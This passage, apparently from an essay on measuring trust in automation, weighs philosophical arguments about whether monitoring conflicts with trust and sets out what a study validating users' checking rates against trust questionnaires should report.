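All of this assumes that trust and checking are separate things, which some philosophers deny. Ding and colleagues took their hypothesis from the philosopher Annette Baier, whose view of trust they summarise as "anti-monitoring". If trusting partly means not checking, then a person who checks is to that extent not trusting, and a weak correlation between checking rates and trust ratings would be a reason to doubt the questionnaire rather than the checking rates.

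Gordon (2022), in *When Monitoring Facilitates Trust*, distinguishes two versions of this idea. On the strong version, a person who monitors someone's performance of a task is thereby not trusting them with it at that time. On the moderate version, monitoring erodes trust. Philosophers have defended the tension between the two in several ways:

- Russell Hardin holds that trusting someone means leaving yourself open to betrayal. Monitoring reduces that vulnerability.
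- Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone see trust as opposed to control, and monitoring as a form of control.
- Jeremy Wanderer and Leo Townsend describe parents who watch their babysitter over a video feed. Most people would say that these parents don't trust the babysitter.

Gordon's first reply uses the example of a relative whom you trust to do a job and can't avoid seeing do it. If you aren't suspicious, seeing her doesn't reduce your trust. Gordon therefore narrows the moderate version to monitoring that shows an intention to reduce risk. Eye trackers can't detect that intention. A driver with nothing else to do will look through the windscreen, and the software will record a glance at the road whether or not she meant to check anything.

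Gordon then argues that even deliberate monitoring can build trust. In one example, Alice discovers after ten years together that her partner Sam has had an affair, and they agree to try again. Alice can no longer rely much on Sam's promises, so she needs other evidence. Couples therapists often support a period of checking in such cases, with access to phones and receipts, as long as it tapers off. In another example, an experienced colleague shadows a new CIA recruit until the recruit has proved competent, because lives depend on her work.

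These cases convincingly counter the claim that monitoring always erodes trust. The therapists' advice and case studies can't establish Gordon's further claim that monitoring is plausibly indispensable for rebuilding trust after an affair. The cases also concern people, who may resent being watched or behave better because of it. But Alice's way of gaining evidence also works with machines. Someone who checks a new chatbot's answers for a month and finds them correct has a reason to trust it, and heavy checking in January would then predict high trust in June.

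The strong version is harder to refute. Its defenders can say that Alice stops trusting Sam, monitors him, and trusts him again only when she stops monitoring. Gordon finds it at least as plausible that Alice keeps some trust throughout, since otherwise she would probably have left. On that reading, she has some trust that Sam will come straight home but still checks that he does. A defender could answer that Alice trusts Sam in general but not, for the moment, to come straight home. The better description seems to depend on whether trust in a particular task comes in degrees, and the scales researchers use are based on the assumption that it does.

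Gordon counts C. Thi Nguyen among those whose remarks suggest the strong version, but Nguyen's view is milder. His *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* describes a kind of trust that people can have in objects, such as a climbing rope or the ground. Someone who trusts a rope in this sense has a settled disposition not to question whether it will hold. This disposition is "not a total cessation of questioning", and a person can keep it while checking occasionally. You might look up one doubtful claim by a friend who knows a lot about films and still accept the next one without question.

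Nguyen's account fits a checking rate better than any single check, because a disposition is seen over many occasions. But it also explains why the rate and the rating could differ. A beginning climber may have excellent reasons to think her rope is safe, and would presumably say so on a questionnaire, yet still be unable to stop worrying. Nguyen also describes a memory researcher who studies how fallible memory is but never questions her own recollection of breakfast. Similarly, a user might give chatbots in general a low rating but accept every answer she gets.

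Even on Nguyen's definition, someone who checks because a rule requires it may not be questioning anything. However trust is defined, anyone who wants to use checking rates in place of questionnaire ratings still has to measure both to find out whether one predicts the other.

### What a validation study should report

A study testing whether checking rates can stand in for trust ratings would need to name its trust scale and publish the exact questions. Yamani and colleagues found that two common scales measure distinct constructs, so a checking rate that tracks one may not track the other. The study should report trust and distrust scores separately as well as combined. It should also define what counts as a check and report how many opportunities each person had to check, how many checks they made, and how long the checks lasted. Finally, it should report how reliable each measure is.

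The timing of the ratings needs as much care as their wording. *Explicit behaviors affected by driver's trust in a driving automation system* (2019) criticises earlier studies for asking about trust only after each run, which hides short-term changes, and uses a continuous rating instead. Continuous rating could distract drivers, so a simpler option is to ask before and after each short block of the task. If the rating before a block predicts the checks in it, trust may be influencing checking. If the checks predict the next rating better, people are probably revising their trust based on what they found. Asking a randomly chosen group only at the end would show whether the questions themselves change how often people check.

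The report should also state how many seconds or points a person loses by checking, and the penalty for missing an error. Ideally, the experimenter would vary the loss from checking at random. Suppose the correlation between checking rates and trust ratings is −0.40 on an interface where a check takes 5 seconds, and −0.10 on another where it takes 30. A company could then use checking rates in place of trust ratings on the first interface but not on the second, and it could not use them to compare the two.

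The study should report the within-person and between-person correlations separately, each with its interval, even if neither is significant. It should also report means and standard deviations so that later reviews can include it. Estimating the between-person correlation as precisely as the within-person one takes many more people. Suppose 40 people each provide ten pairs of trust ratings and checking rates, and both correlations are −0.31. If the pairs are independent after each person's averages are subtracted, the within-person interval runs from about −0.40 to −0.21. The between-person interval runs from −0.57 to 0.00, and narrowing it to about 0.10 either side of the estimate would take around 315 people.

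Testing whether checking rates can stand in for trust ratings when comparing designs would take a series of experiments, because each pair of designs gives only one difference in trust and one in checking. Researchers who already run such comparisons could add a trust questionnaire and publish both differences, even when the two measures conflict.
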